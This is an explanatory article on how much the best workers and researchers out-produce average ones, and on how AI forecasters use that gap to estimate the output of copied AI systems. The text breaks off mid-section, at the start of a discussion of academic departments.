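# Could AI systems match the most productive people? The gap between average and best performance and its use in forecasts of AI's impact

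## What is the argument, and what would it mean to match the best?

People who do the same job differ in how much they produce. One proofreader gets through more pages in a day than another, and some physicists' papers attract far more citations than others'. The spread of output per person within one kind of work is called its productivity distribution. Economists, organisational psychologists and scholars who count scientific publications have all studied such distributions, often with little contact between the fields.

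Forecasters now also use the same measurements to estimate how much a workforce of AI systems could produce. If a developer builds one system as good as the best person at a job, it can run thousands of copies, and the whole workforce might perform at a level that few people ever reach.

### The argument in four steps

1. In many kinds of work, the best people produce far more than the average person.
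2. An AI system could equal the best person.
3. Whoever runs the system can copy it, as often as the supply of computing power allows.
4. The average AI worker would then perform like the best human, and output would rise by about the size of the gap.

The gap between average and best performance is the ratio of the best performers' output to mean output, and the forecaster has to state which percentile counts as best. The copying argument is that if one AI system matches the best person at a job, all its copies do too, so the average performance of the AI workforce equals its best.

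The claim about people rests on data, but the claim about AI is a supposition. Daniel and Todd's research review, *How much does performance differ between people?*, found that in fields where a few people dominate, the top 1% account for anywhere from 4% to more than 80% of the total. *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, an interview published by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, starts by supposing a machine that does the work of top professionals on 20 watts, roughly the power of a human brain. A cent's worth of electricity would then buy medical advice or research that costs hundreds of dollars today. The economists Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) formally model a similar premise, in which AI supplies "genius on demand". They conclude that in the short run human geniuses would move to the questions furthest from existing knowledge, where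 they keep the largest advantage over AI.

*What fully automated firms will look like*, an essay on Dwarkesh Patel's website developed with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, illustrates the copying step. It imagines Google with a million AI equivalents of Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer, two star engineers, "with all their skills, judgment, and tacit knowledge intact". Its author is only 25% sure that the essay roughly describes how such firms will work. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) conclude that with superhuman AI researchers, "the average ability level will rise to the maximum ability level". They define a superhuman AI researcher as a system that does the job of the best human AI researcher, but faster and cheaply enough to run in many copies.

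Copying also adds workers, and software may work faster than people do. Kokotajlo and Lifland count these gains separately from the gain in competence. Their superhuman researchers are 30 times as numerous as the company's human staff and finish tasks 30 times as fast. Only the gain in competence, from the present mix of staff to the level of the best, depends on the gap between average and best human performance.

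In one variant of the argument, people still do the physical work. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, consider AI-directed human labour, in which AI systems give workers detailed, real-time instructions and might follow each worker through a phone's camera and microphone. Output rises if the instructions bring an ordinary worker close to the standard of the best one.

Forecasters care about the gap between average and best performance because they can measure it now. No one can yet observe a workforce in which every AI worker equals the best person at a whole job, but there are decades of data on how much better the best people are than the rest, and forecasters can use that figure as a multiplier when they model a future system. Kokotajlo and Lifland do this for AI research, and Davidson and Hadshar do it for manual work. *AI's most important number has never been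 measured*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that if AI helps by raising everyone to the level of the best performer, the total gain cannot exceed the gap between best and average, and a distribution "can only be compressed once". A system that surpassed the best person would exceed that limit, and Kokotajlo and Lifland use the gap to define how far. The next stage in their forecast, a superintelligent AI researcher, is twice as many doublings above the company's best researcher as the best is above the median. If the best were worth four median researchers (two doublings), the labour of such a system would be worth that of sixteen of the best (four doublings).

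### A test, a job and a field

"Matching the best" can mean several things, and a forecast that slides from one to another will usually come out too high.

The easiest claim to establish is that an AI system matches the best person on a test task. An examiner sets the task in advance, defines success and provides the materials.

Claiming that AI could match that person's output in a real job, month after month, goes further. Part of a top performer's output depends on job context, meaning the knowledge, relationships, equipment and authority that belong to a particular post, team or firm and do not move with the worker. An engineer who has worked on one codebase for ten years, for example, knows why its unusual parts were written that way and whom to ask about them. *What fully automated firms will look like* assumes that tacit knowledge can be copied along with skill, which would remove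 this problem. According to a footnote in the same essay, however, General Motors could hire any number of Tesla's engineers, or clone people of equal skill, and still lack Tesla's self-driving model and the driving data used to build it.

Much of a researcher's job depends on research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run and interpreting their results. *My Research Process*, a guide posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses the term more broadly, for all the intuitions and judgments that guide a project, and says people acquire taste slowly because feedback takes so long to arrive. The slow feedback also makes taste hard to test. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect AI to take over coding experiments before it takes over choosing them, partly because code is easier to check.

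Raising the output of a whole field is a larger claim still, because a field also depends on things that the new workers don't supply. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that many fast copies of a system equal to the best human coder would speed up the writing of research code by about 100 times. For AI research as a whole, they guess a progress multiplier of 5, meaning that AI software would improve as much in one week with AI help as in five weeks without it. The overall gain is much smaller because researchers still have to wait for experiments to run, argue about the results and decide what to try next.

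A firm or an economy can produce more by working better or by using more inputs. Economists separate the two with total factor productivity, which is output relative to all measured inputs combined, including labour and capital. A factory that doubles its production by doubling its staff and machines has not raised its total factor productivity.

### The best, compared with whom?

Suppose ten people do the same job. Nine produce 10 units a day and one produces 30. Total output is 120 units, so the mean is 12, while the median, the output of someone in the middle of the ranking, is 10. The best worker therefore produces 3 times the median but 2.5 times the mean. If everyone produced 30 units, total output would rise from 120 to 300, also a factor of 2.5.

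The ratio to the median overstates the gain because the old total already included the star's 30 units, and levelling up doesn't raise the star's own output. The more a group's output depends on a few people at the top, the further the mean rises above the median and the larger the overstatement.

Kokotajlo and Lifland ran into this problem. They asked friends who worked, or had worked, at OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone in the company were as good as the best, compared with a company where everyone was as good as the median. The median of the eight answers was 6.25 times. But no real company consists entirely of median researchers. They judged that going from the actual staff to an all-best staff captures half of that speed-up, and settled on about 2.5. (It is half on a multiplicative scale: 2.5 times 2.5 is 6.25.)

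The meaning of "the best" also depends on which group of people is being compared. Kokotajlo and Lifland measure their superhuman researcher against the staff of one company, but their artificial superintelligence against professionals across a whole field. Even if the work is the same, the best person in a larger group is likely to be further above average. On a bell curve, the best of 100 people is on average about 2.5 standard deviations (the usual measure of spread) above the mean, and the best of 10,000 is about 3.9 above. Gaps between people may also be wider at a selective employer than in the profession at large. Daniel and Todd found some signs that a few people take a larger share of the total inside more elite groups, though they do not know how general the pattern is.

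The size of the gap also depends on what is counted. The film site IMDb rates films from 1 to 10, so no film can score more than ten times another, but box-office takings have no upper limit. Directors who look close together on ratings can therefore look very far apart on takings.

Finally, past output depends partly on luck. Realised performance is what someone actually achieved, while predictable performance is what an observer could have expected of them beforehand. 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity?*, a plain-language summary of the Daniel and Todd review, uses the lottery as an example of pure luck, since winnings differ enormously although every ticket had the same chance. A perfect copy of last year's winner would have no better chance than anyone else this year. The copying argument therefore applies only to the predictable part of a performance gap.

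### Two formulas

Many studies report how widely output varies, and readers have to infer how much the very best workers produce. The common measure of this variation is the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of output divided by mean output. For the ten workers above, the standard deviation is 6 units and the mean is 12, so the coefficient of variation is 0.5.

To get from there to the top performers, a forecaster has to assume a shape. If output follows a normal distribution, the symmetrical bell curve, then

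average output of the top 1% ÷ mean output ≈ 1 + 2.67 × coefficient of variation

where 2.67 is the average distance of the top 1% from the mean, counted in standard deviations. A coefficient of 0.2 puts the top 1% at about 1.5 times the mean, and 0.5 puts them at about 2.3 times. For a single point on the curve, the forecaster replaces 2.67 with the number of standard deviations at that point. Davidson and Hadshar go three standard deviations out, and from a coefficient of 0.2 they get 1 + 3 × 0.2, or 1.6 times the mean.

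The other common assumption is a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of output follows the bell curve. Then

output at a given percentile ÷ median output = exp(z × σ)

where exp means raising the number e, about 2.718, to the power in brackets. The letter z stands for how many standard deviations the percentile lies above the middle of a bell curve: 1.28 for the 90th percentile, 2.33 for the 99th, 3.09 for the 99.9th. Sigma (σ) is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of output, and it measures how far apart people are in proportional terms. With σ at 0.5, each step of one standard deviation multiplies output by about 1.65, and someone at the 99th percentile produces 3.2 times the median. With σ at 1 the figure is about 10 times.

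That is a ratio to the median, so the warning from the ten-worker example applies. The mean of a lognormal distribution is exp(σ²/2) times its median. When σ is 1, the mean is 1.65 times the median, so the tenfold ratio to the median becomes a ratio of about 6.2 to the mean.

The right shape depends partly on how the work gets done. According to 80,000 Hours, output tends to have a thin tail when it is the sum of many separate contributions, and a heavy tail when it is the product of several abilities. If a task has twenty steps that must all go right, someone who gets each step right 95% of the time will complete the task about 36% of the time. Someone who gets each step right 99% of the time will complete it about 82% of the time, more than twice as often.

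In a heavy-tailed distribution, a few extreme performers account for a large share of the total. *My notes on searching for outliers*, another Effective Altruism Forum post, uses income as an example. The top 1% worldwide live on $45,000 a year and the median person on $2,500, whereas the tallest people are only a few feet taller than average. Daniel and Todd formally define a tail as heavy if raising a threshold increases the average amount by which those above it exceed it. In practice, they advise asking how heavy a tail is, because some heavy-tailed distributions barely differ from a bell curve over the range anyone will ever observe.

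The choice of curve matters most at the top of the distribution, where the copying argument gets its figure. With a coefficient of variation of 0.5, the 99th percentile is 2.2 times the mean on a normal curve and 2.7 times on a lognormal one. For the best person in ten thousand, the figures are 2.9 and 5.2. Data on such people are scarce, and the fit is sensitive to small choices. Daniel and Todd describe an analyst who ran two standard software packages on the same record of weeks that authors had spent on the *New York Times* bestseller list. The packages chose slightly different starting points for the tail, and the top 1% of authors held 71% of all the weeks on one fit and 46% on the other.

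## How far apart are average and best workers in ordinary jobs?

In jobs with countable output, such as sorting mail or proofreading, the gap is modest, with the top 1% of workers producing about one and a half to two times the average. The gap is probably wider in law and medicine, though the evidence there is weaker. Most of these figures go back to *Individual differences in output variability as a function of job complexity* (Hunter, Schmidt and Judiesch, 1990), a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many earlier studies.

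### Counting output in everyday jobs

The work psychologists Hunter, Schmidt and Judiesch studied whether people's performance differs more in complex jobs, meaning those that require more information processing. For simpler jobs, such as machine operator, mail handler, file clerk and proofreader, they used counts of what people produced. The coefficient of variation was about 19% in low-complexity jobs, 32% in medium-complexity jobs such as cook, and 48% in high-complexity jobs such as attorney and physician. It was considerably larger in sales jobs, which they treated separately.

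Hunter and colleagues first corrected the raw data for measurement error. If a researcher counts output over a short period, one proofreader may have a bad week and another a good one, making them look further apart than they are, so this correction shrinks the spread. They then corrected for range restriction. Employers turn away the applicants they expect to do badly, so the people in a job resemble one another more than the people who applied for it, and this correction widens the spread again. The final figures therefore describe applicants, as Daniel and Todd note in their tables, rather than the people who hold the jobs.

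These corrections can change a conclusion. In 1983 Schmidt and Hunter argued that paying people per item narrows differences in output, because output varied less between workers under piece rates than under hourly pay. *Between-Worker Variability in Output under Piece-Rate versus Hourly Pay Systems* (Judiesch and Schmidt, 2000) found that this gap between the pay systems disappeared after correcting for measurement error. Researchers also disagree about how to make the corrections. Daniel and Todd cite two meta-analyses of how well tests of general mental ability predict job performance. One found a correlation of 0.51 and the other 0.22, because the two analyses corrected for range restriction and unreliable measurement differently. The second digits of 19%, 32% and 48% are therefore unreliable.

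With the bell-curve formula, the average output of the top 1% of applicants works out as follows:

- low complexity: 1 + 2.67 × 0.19 ≈ 1.5 times the mean
- medium complexity: 1 + 2.67 × 0.32 ≈ 1.85 times the mean
- high complexity: 1 + 2.67 × 0.48 ≈ 2.3 times the mean

The copying argument, however, compares AI with the people who now do the work, and the ratios should be lower among them because employers have already selected them from a pool of applicants. If an employer could rank applicants perfectly and hired the better half, the top 1% of hires in a high-complexity job would produce about 1.7 times as much as the average hire, instead of 2.3 times. In a low-complexity job, the ratio would fall from 1.5 to about 1.35. Real employers choose much less accurately, so the true reduction is smaller.

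Hunter and colleagues did not believe that the bell curve applied to high-complexity jobs, because a normal distribution has no floor. With a coefficient of variation of 0.475, zero output lies only 2.1 standard deviations below the mean, so the curve implies that nearly 2% of applicants would have negative output. (For medium-complexity jobs, the figure is less than one in a thousand.) Daniel and Todd find this a weak reason for rejecting the curve, since the true distribution might be a bell curve cut off at some minimum. They add that Hunter and colleagues seem to have assumed normality for the other jobs without testing the tails. If output in the complex jobs followed a lognormal curve with the same coefficient of variation, the top 1% would produce about 3 times the mean. A reasonable range for the top 1% in such jobs is therefore 2.3 to 3 times the mean.

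Daniel and Todd's own figures for the simpler jobs are much higher, apparently because of an error. They say the top 1% produce 3.0% of output in low-complexity jobs and 3.7% in medium-complexity ones. The second figure would require the top 1% to produce 3.7 times the mean. But another of their tables puts even the best applicant in ten thousand at 2.2 times the median, and on a bell curve the median and the mean are the same. The formula gives shares of 1.5% and 1.85%, half of what they printed. 80,000 Hours repeats the higher figures in its summary ("3–4% of all output").

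The error affects one of the review's arguments. Daniel and Todd observe that the 3.7% figure for cooks is close to the 4.0% of papers that the most prolific 1% of scientists write, and conclude that a thin-tailed job and a heavy-tailed one can look similar in practice. With the corrected figure, the scientists' share is more than twice the cooks'.

### Bell curve or long tail?

*The Best and the Rest* (O'Boyle and Aguinis, 2012) compared how well a bell curve and a Pareto distribution, also known as a power law, fitted job performance in 198 samples covering 633,263 people. The Pareto distribution fitted better in 186 of them. On a Pareto distribution, doubling a performance threshold cuts the number of people above it by the same factor, however high the threshold already is, so extreme performers are far more common than on a bell curve. Researchers had assumed for decades that job performance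 followed a bell curve, and some had adjusted their data to fit one.

O'Boyle and Aguinis counted researchers' articles in leading journals, entertainers' award nominations and bestseller listings, politicians' terms in office, and athletes' goals, wins and errors. Their samples included no file clerks. They left out any sample in which a supervisor's rating was the only measure, because employers often tell supervisors to spread their ratings along a bell curve, and the ratings would then show that shape even if performance did not.

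A normal distribution can greatly underestimate the number of top performers. Of the 3,313 Grammy nominees in their data, it predicts that about 5 would have more than ten nominations, but 64 did. They also calculated that it predicts no more than 13 members of the US House of Representatives would have served more than 13 terms, but 173 had.

The Pareto curve fits data like these better than a normal distribution does, but that doesn't establish that it is right, because a normal distribution fits them badly. The average Grammy nominee had two nominations, with a standard deviation of 2.8, so a normal distribution would give nearly a quarter of nominees fewer than zero. According to Daniel and Todd, the statisticians Clauset, Shalizi and Newman re-examined 24 data sets in which earlier authors had reported power laws. They could rule out a power law in seven, and in all but one of the rest,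 some other heavy-tailed curve fitted about as well. Forecasters therefore can't confidently use the Pareto fit to estimate the output of the very best performers.

Beck, Beatty and Sackett (2014), in *On the Distribution of Job Performance*, replied that the extreme results probably came from how O'Boyle and Aguinis measured performance. They listed seven conditions a measure must meet before it can support conclusions about the distribution of job performance. Their own examples of roughly normally distributed output include the average time call-centre employees take to handle a call.

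Both sides of the dispute have used basketball data. O'Boyle and Aguinis examined the career point totals of 3,932 National Basketball Association (NBA) players and found that 71% fell below the mean. Beck and colleagues looked at points per minute on court and found no heavy tail. A career total is a player's scoring rate multiplied by the minutes he plays per season and the number of seasons he lasts. Coaches give better scorers more minutes and teams keep them longer, so a moderate difference in scoring rate becomes a very large difference in total points.

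O'Boyle and Aguinis had partly anticipated this. They repeated the test within single teams and single seasons, and the Pareto curve still fitted better in 84 of 94 cases. But those samples had only 9 to 30 athletes each, and limiting the test to one season doesn't control for how many minutes a coach gives each player.

According to Daniel and Todd, Beck and colleagues compared the bell curve only with an exponential curve, partly because their software could not fit a Pareto curve to several of the data sets. An exponential curve is on the border between light and heavy tails, so the comparison could not show whether a heavier-tailed curve would have fit even better.

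Much of this disagreement is about what to count. The copying argument depends on how much a person produces per hour, given the same opportunities as everyone else, because whoever runs the AI system decides how many hours each copy works. Points per minute are closer to that measure than career points. For an office or workshop, the counts that Hunter and colleagues pooled are a better guide than award nominations.

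### Fields where a few people take most of the total

Daniel and Todd also give the share of the top 1% in several fields outside ordinary jobs. Among the 200 leading directors of American films, the top 1% account for 7.1% of box-office takings. Among musicians with at least 282 weeks in the Billboard Hot 100, the American singles chart, they account for 5% of all the weeks. Among novelists with at least six weeks on the *New York Times* bestseller list, the share is 46% on the lower of the two fits described earlier. Among companies funded by Y Combinator, which invests in very young start-ups, the top 1% account for more than 80% of the market value.

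Dividing a share by 1% turns it into a ratio to the average. The top novelists spend 46 times as many weeks on the list as the average author in that group, and the top start-ups are worth more than 80 times as much as the average start-up.

These averages describe people who are already exceptional. A musician with 282 weeks in the chart is far more successful than the average musician, so the ratio of the best to the average of all working musicians would almost certainly be much larger. The director and musician figures also come from fitted curves, and the top 1% of 200 directors is two people.

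80,000 Hours lists some conditions that make output heavy-tailed: the work is complex and autonomous, there is no ceiling on what one person can produce, and success attracts more success. A novelist meets all of them. Once she has written a book, a publisher can sell a million copies without any more effort from her, and readers who liked it will buy the next one. A cook can serve only a limited number of people because each meal takes new work.

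The copying argument has a further difficulty because one person's success in these fields comes partly at the expense of someone else's. The Hot 100 has a hundred places each week, and it would still have a hundred if every musician became as good as the best. A forecaster who used the 46-fold ratio as a multiplier would therefore predict an impossible increase in the total number of weeks on the chart. Bestseller lists, Grammy nominations and seats in the House of Representatives are limited in the same way. Total takings and company values can grow, but audiences have limited time and money. Counts of letters sorted or pages proofread don't have this problem. If everyone sorted as fast as the best sorter, more letters would get sorted, as long as there were enough letters to sort.

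### The ten-times programmer

Programming matters more here than most occupations because forecasters expect AI to transform it early and because it is associated with a particular figure, a tenfold gap in output. Daniel and Todd state that some software engineers have ten times the output of others. They note that people very commonly make a stronger claim, that the best programmers have ten times the output of the *average*. A well-known Netflix slide deck on company culture puts the best people in creative work at ten times the average, without citing a source. In the *Wall Street Journal*, a Google executive put the difference at 300 times, though he was talking about value, not quantity of code.

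The number comes from an experiment by Sackman, Erikson and Grant (1968), which tested whether programmers worked faster at a live terminal or by handing in their programs and waiting for the results. The differences between the two methods were small compared with the differences between people. Among twelve experienced programmers, the slowest took 28 times as long as the fastest to debug one of the programs.

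That is a ratio of best to worst, which can be large even when the best person is not far above average. If twelve people's output follows a bell curve with the coefficient of variation that Hunter and colleagues found for complex jobs, then on average the best of them would produce about 1.8 times the mean and the worst about 0.23 times, a ratio of roughly eight to one. Replacing all twelve with copies of the best would raise total output to only about 1.8 times its original level. The ratio depends heavily on how badly the worst person did, so one programmer who got stuck for a few days is enough to make it very large.

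Lutz Prechelt reexamined the experiment in 1999 and argued that the 28-to-1 figure was misleading because it compared people who had worked under different conditions and rested on only two individuals. He proposed comparing a typical member of the fastest quarter with a typical member of the slowest quarter, which gives far smaller ratios. The ratio of fast to average workers is smaller still.

The other problem with a single task is that programmers have good days and bad days. Researchers at the Software Engineering Institute, a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University, studied programmers who had each completed several exercises and found that much of the variation was in the same programmer's performance from day to day. This is the measurement error that Hunter and colleagues corrected for, and copying the person who was fastest on one task would not reproduce the good day that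 contributed to the result. Programmers do differ from one another, and Daniel and Todd list a 1994 study by G. E. Bryan that reported heavy-tailed output. But none of this supports the claim that the best programmer is ten times as productive as the average one.

### Why not use wages?

Few employers publish what each worker produces, but pay data exist for nearly every occupation. Employers don't pay people exactly what their work is worth, however, so the spread of wages can overstate or understate the spread of productivity.

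Hourly pay hides differences in output, because two mail sorters on the same rate earn the same even if one sorts 50% more letters. Promotion and seniority also affect pay. Daniel and Todd summarise a meta-analysis by Ng and colleagues of 27 possible predictors of salary. The five best were education, "political knowledge & skills", cognitive ability, work experience and age, and even these were weak, with correlations of 0.26 to 0.29. Some of the five surely make people more productive too, but skill at office politics can raise a person's salary without raising the firm's output.

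Among top earners, pay can exaggerate differences in productivity. In the ten highest-paying American professions, which include medicine and law, Daniel and Todd put income at the 99th percentile at between 6.6 and 28 times the median. The equivalent ratio for output in high-complexity jobs is only 2.1 if we assume a bell curve and use the coefficient from Hunter and colleagues. Part of the gap between these figures may reflect real differences in output, since nobody has a good measure of what a lawyer produces. But a senior partner's income includes a share of the fees that junior lawyers earn, and a client with a billion dollars at stake will pay a great deal for a lawyer who is slightly more likely to win. Annual income also rises with hours worked. Worldwide income figures are even less useful because they mix occupations and countries, and people who do the same job can earn very different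 amounts in different countries.

### The ratios side by side

The first three rows come closest to the data required for the copying argument, though they describe applicants. In the rows for mean output, the "top 1%" figure is the average for everyone in that group.

| Population | Best performers | Compared with | Measure | Ratio | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants, low-complexity jobs | Top 1% | Mean | Output, bell curve assumed | 1.5 | Calculated from Hunter and colleagues |
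| Applicants, medium-complexity jobs | Top 1% | Mean | Output, bell curve assumed | 1.85 | Calculated from Hunter and colleagues |
| Applicants, high-complexity jobs | Top 1% | Mean | Output, bell curve or lognormal | 2.3 or 3 | Calculated from Hunter and colleagues |
| Applicants, medium-complexity jobs | 99th percentile | Median | Output, bell curve assumed | 1.7 | Daniel and Todd |
| Twelve experienced programmers | Fastest | Slowest | Time to debug one program | 28 | Sackman, Erikson and Grant |
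| Musicians with at least 282 weeks in the Hot 100 | Top 1% | Mean | Weeks in the chart | 5 | Daniel and Todd |
| 200 leading US film directors | Top 1% | Mean | Box-office takings | 7.1 | Daniel and Todd |
| Novelists with at least 6 weeks on the bestseller list | Top 1% | Mean | Weeks on the list | 46 | Daniel and Todd |
| Companies funded by Y Combinator | Top 1% | Mean | Market value | More than 80 | Daniel and Todd |
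| Ten highest-paying US professions | 99th percentile | Median | Annual income before tax | 6.6 to 28 | Daniel and Todd |

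## How far apart are average and best researchers, and how much of the gap is the researcher?

Among scientists with long careers, the top 1% receive about seven times as many citations as the average and write about four times as many papers. Luck explains most of the variation from one paper to the next but little of the variation between whole careers. It is harder to separate the researcher's contribution from that of the department and laboratory staff, and a copy of the researcher would reproduce only the researcher's own contribution.

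### Counting papers

In 1926 Alfred Lotka counted the contributions of chemists listed in *Chemical Abstracts* from 1907 to 1916 and of physicists listed in a German chronology of their field. He found that the number of people with n contributions was about 1/n² of the number with one, as summarised in *Lotka's frequency distribution of scientific productivity* (Coile, 1977). For every 100 people who made one contribution, about 25 made two, 11 made three and one made ten. About 60% of all contributors made only one contribution.

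Under this rule the median author has one paper, but the mean depends on the maximum number of papers an author can write. If the maximum is 100, the top 1% of authors write nearly a fifth of all papers, so they average almost 20 times the mean. If it is 1,000, they write nearly two fifths. These ratios are a poor guide to what copying could achieve, because most of Lotka's authors hardly did any research, and nobody would staff a laboratory with them. They probably included students who published once and left.

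The gap is much smaller among people who keep publishing. The 4.0% share mentioned earlier, for the most prolific 1% of scientists, describes people with long careers. Daniel and Todd found the same share for the top 1% among mathematicians with at least 133 publications. The gap is larger in the journal *Nature*. Among scientists who published the equivalent of at least one single-authored paper there between 1958 and 2008, the top 1% wrote 14% of the papers, with credit split among coauthors. But *Nature* accepts few papers, so this share reflects success in competing for space as well as output.

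### Small advantages multiply

In *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories* (1957), the physicist William Shockley counted publications by research staff at American laboratories, including Los Alamos and Brookhaven. The counts roughly followed a lognormal distribution.

Shockley's explanation was that a paper requires several abilities and that output depends on their product. He listed eight: finding a good problem, working on it, recognising a worthwhile result, deciding when to stop and write it up, writing adequately, learning from criticism, having the determination to submit the paper, and persisting with any changes the journal wants. A researcher who is better than a colleague by the same proportion at all eight would produce:

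- 2.1 times as much if 10% better at each (1.1 multiplied by itself eight times)
- 4.3 times as much if 20% better at each
- 10 times as much if a third better at each
- 26 times as much if 50% better at each

Few people are 50% better at everything, so the gap in a real laboratory depends on whether the same people excel at several factors. Suppose one standard deviation on each factor multiplies output by about 1.22 (a σ of 0.2). If the eight factors are unrelated, the σ of total output is 0.2 × √8, or about 0.57, and someone at the 99th percentile produces 3.7 times the median. If people who are good at one factor are equally good at all the others, σ rises to 1.6 and that person produces about 41 times the median.

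Because Shockley's factors multiply, a single weakness can also greatly reduce output. An AI system that matched the best researcher on seven of the factors but had a tenth of that person's ability on the eighth would produce a tenth as much.

However, the shape of the distribution does not prove that ability caused it. Aguinis, O'Boyle and colleagues (2016) explain star performers in research, sales, sports, manufacturing and other work by cumulative advantage, in which early success makes later success easier. A young physicist whose first paper does well may get a grant, use it to hire students and publish more papers with them. This process could lead a few people to produce most of the output even if everyone started with the same ability.

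### Separating the researcher from luck

Telling ability from chance requires many results from the same person. *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (Sinatra, Wang and colleagues, 2016) followed 2,887 physicists who had published in the *Physical Review* journals for at least 20 years. Each had published at least ten papers, with no gap longer than five years. The study measured each paper's impact by the number of citations it had ten years after publication.

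A physicist's most-cited paper was equally likely to be their first, their last or any in between. When Sinatra and colleagues shuffled the order of each physicist's papers, the timing of the most-cited paper looked the same as before. Physicists were more likely to publish their most-cited paper in some years than in others only because they published more papers in those years.

Sinatra and colleagues tested whether success is pure luck, using a model in which every paper draws its citations from the same distribution, whoever wrote it, so that scientists differ only in how many papers they write. The model did not fit the real data, in which the most successful papers came from people whose other papers also did well.

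They then proposed that

citations of a paper = Q × p

where Q is a number that belongs to the scientist and stays the same throughout a career, and p is a new random draw for each paper from a distribution that all scientists share. They describe p as the potential of the project and Q as the scientist's ability to make the most of it. A lasting skill at choosing projects would also count towards Q, because it would raise the citations of all that person's papers. Q therefore includes research taste.

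Three of the physicists wrote about 100 papers each, but their Q values were 9.99, 3.31 and 1.49. According to the model, if a scientist with a Q of 1.2 writes 100 papers, their most cited paper will get about 30 citations on average. A scientist with a Q of 10 will get about 250 for theirs. Doubling the number of papers would add seven citations to the first scientist's top paper and more than 50 to the second's.

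Daniel and Todd used the fitted model to calculate how unequal each part is:

| Quantity | Share of the top 1% | 99th percentile ÷ median |
|---|---|---|
| Luck (p), for each paper | 8.7% | 9.4 |
| Personal factor (Q) | 3.1% | 2.9 |
| Papers written in a career | 4.0% | 3.8 |
| Citations over a career | 7.2% | 7.5 |

These figures come from lognormal curves fitted to the records. Daniel and Todd point out that Sinatra and colleagues did not compare the lognormal with other heavy-tailed curves, so the figures are least reliable for the very best scientists.

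For a single paper, luck (p) matters far more than Q. The variance of the logarithm is 0.93 for p and 0.21 for Q, so luck accounts for 82% of the combined variance. Over a career, good and bad luck largely cancel out. The median physicist in the sample wrote about 28 papers, and luck accounts for less than a tenth of the spread in career totals.

The fitted figures imply that differences in the number of papers contribute more to the gap in total citations than differences in Q do, although Daniel and Todd conclude that career totals differ mainly because of Q. Doubling either one doubles the expected total, but the number of papers varies more, with a log variance of 0.33 compared with 0.21 for Q. This matters for copying because the number of papers depends partly on how many hours a scientist works and how many people help.

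### Does the personal factor last?

Sinatra and colleagues tested whether Q was stable by estimating it separately from the first and second halves of the work of 823 physicists with at least 50 papers each. For 95% of the physicists, the two estimates differed by no more than chance would explain.

They also tried to use scientists' early papers to predict their later h-index, the largest number h for which a scientist has h papers with at least h citations each. They estimated Q from the first 20 papers of scientists who eventually wrote at least 100. By the fortieth paper, 71% of these scientists had an h-index within two standard deviations of the prediction, compared with the roughly 95% expected if the model were exactly right. Daniel and Todd add that for scientists with more than 70 papers, about 40% of predictions were off by more than two standard deviations. They also note that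 the h-index keeps rising as old papers gather citations, which makes it easier to predict than the quality of future work.

Sinatra and colleagues also found that Q identified Nobel laureates better than total citations, the h-index or the number of papers did, even when they estimated Q from early work. Daniel and Todd report that ranking researchers by number of papers was barely better than chance. This is some evidence that Q captures more than how often someone publishes. But prize committees may notice citations too, so the prizes are not a fully independent check on Q.

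*Success and luck in creative careers* (2019) applied the same equation to people in creative fields outside science and found that it reproduced their career impact well. A person has to do well consistently to have a high Q, so a single hit is not enough.

But careers are less steady than the equation implies. *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017) modifies the model so that a person's Q can rise for a time. Daniel and Todd explain that a streak can start at any point in a career, but a scientist's two most-cited papers tend to be closer together in time than they would be if Q never changed. An AI system that equalled a scientist in the middle of a streak would keep the advantage only if the streak came from skill or method. If the scientist had simply found a productive topic, the advantage would end when the topic ran out.

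*Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021) questions whether Q measures ability. It starts from an older model in which scientists pick a few papers at random, cite them and copy some of their references. A paper that already has many citations appears in more reference lists, so more people copy it, whatever its merits. According to the 2021 paper, the original model contradicts the findings of Sinatra and colleagues, but an upgraded version could also explain them. If so, a good fit to the Q equation is not enough to show that the most-cited scientists are more talented.

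A stable Q might also reflect where someone works. Sinatra and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how Q depends on a scientist's education, institution, gender or subfield, and that their equation would be the same if Q reflected these. They found that leaving out any one collaborator made little difference to Q, but this test would not detect the benefit of always having a large group, because the rest of the group would still be there.

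### Ability that shows before the career

One way to rule out the effect of the laboratory is to measure people before they join one. The economists Agarwal and Gaulé (2018) followed contestants in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school pupils with a maximum score of 42. Daniel and Todd report that each additional point was associated with 2.6% more mathematics publications and 4.5% more citations later in life. If these percentages compound, a contestant who scored ten points higher than another would write about 29% more papers and receive about 55% more citations.

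To check whether high scorers did better only because they were more likely to become mathematicians or get into better universities, Agarwal and Gaulé repeated the analysis for contestants who went on to take a doctorate in mathematics, and then compared people who had competed in the same year and taken their doctorates at the same university. The relationship was almost as strong in both cases. Olympiad gold medallists were also about a hundred times as likely as people with doctorates from the ten best mathematics programmes to win a Fields Medal, the most prestigious award in mathematics.

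Daniel and Todd describe a similar result for a wider range of work. Park, Lubinski and Benbow followed 1,586 people who had scored in the top 1% on a mathematics test at age 13. Even within this group, those with higher scores were more likely to have a patent or a scientific publication later, and differences in their highest degree did not explain this pattern.

These studies are good evidence that some of the gap comes from the researchers themselves and is predictable years in advance. The part they can measure is fairly small. Ten points is almost a quarter of the Olympiad scale but is associated with only about 50% more citations, while the 99th-percentile scientist in the earlier table has 7.5 times the median. But a six-problem exam can't measure most of the abilities on Shockley's list, so the full personal difference is probably larger.

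How much a talented person produces also depends on where they come from. Agarwal and Gaulé found that International Mathematical Olympiad contestants from poorer countries went on to produce much less mathematics than contestants from rich countries with the same score.

### Department and staff

Researchers at prestigious universities publish more, either because those universities hire better people or because they make the people they hire more productive. Way, Morgan and colleagues (2019) tried to separate the two explanations in *Productivity, Prominence, and the Effects of Academic Environment*, a study of 2,453 early-career academics at all 205 doctorate-granting computer science departments in the United States and Canada.

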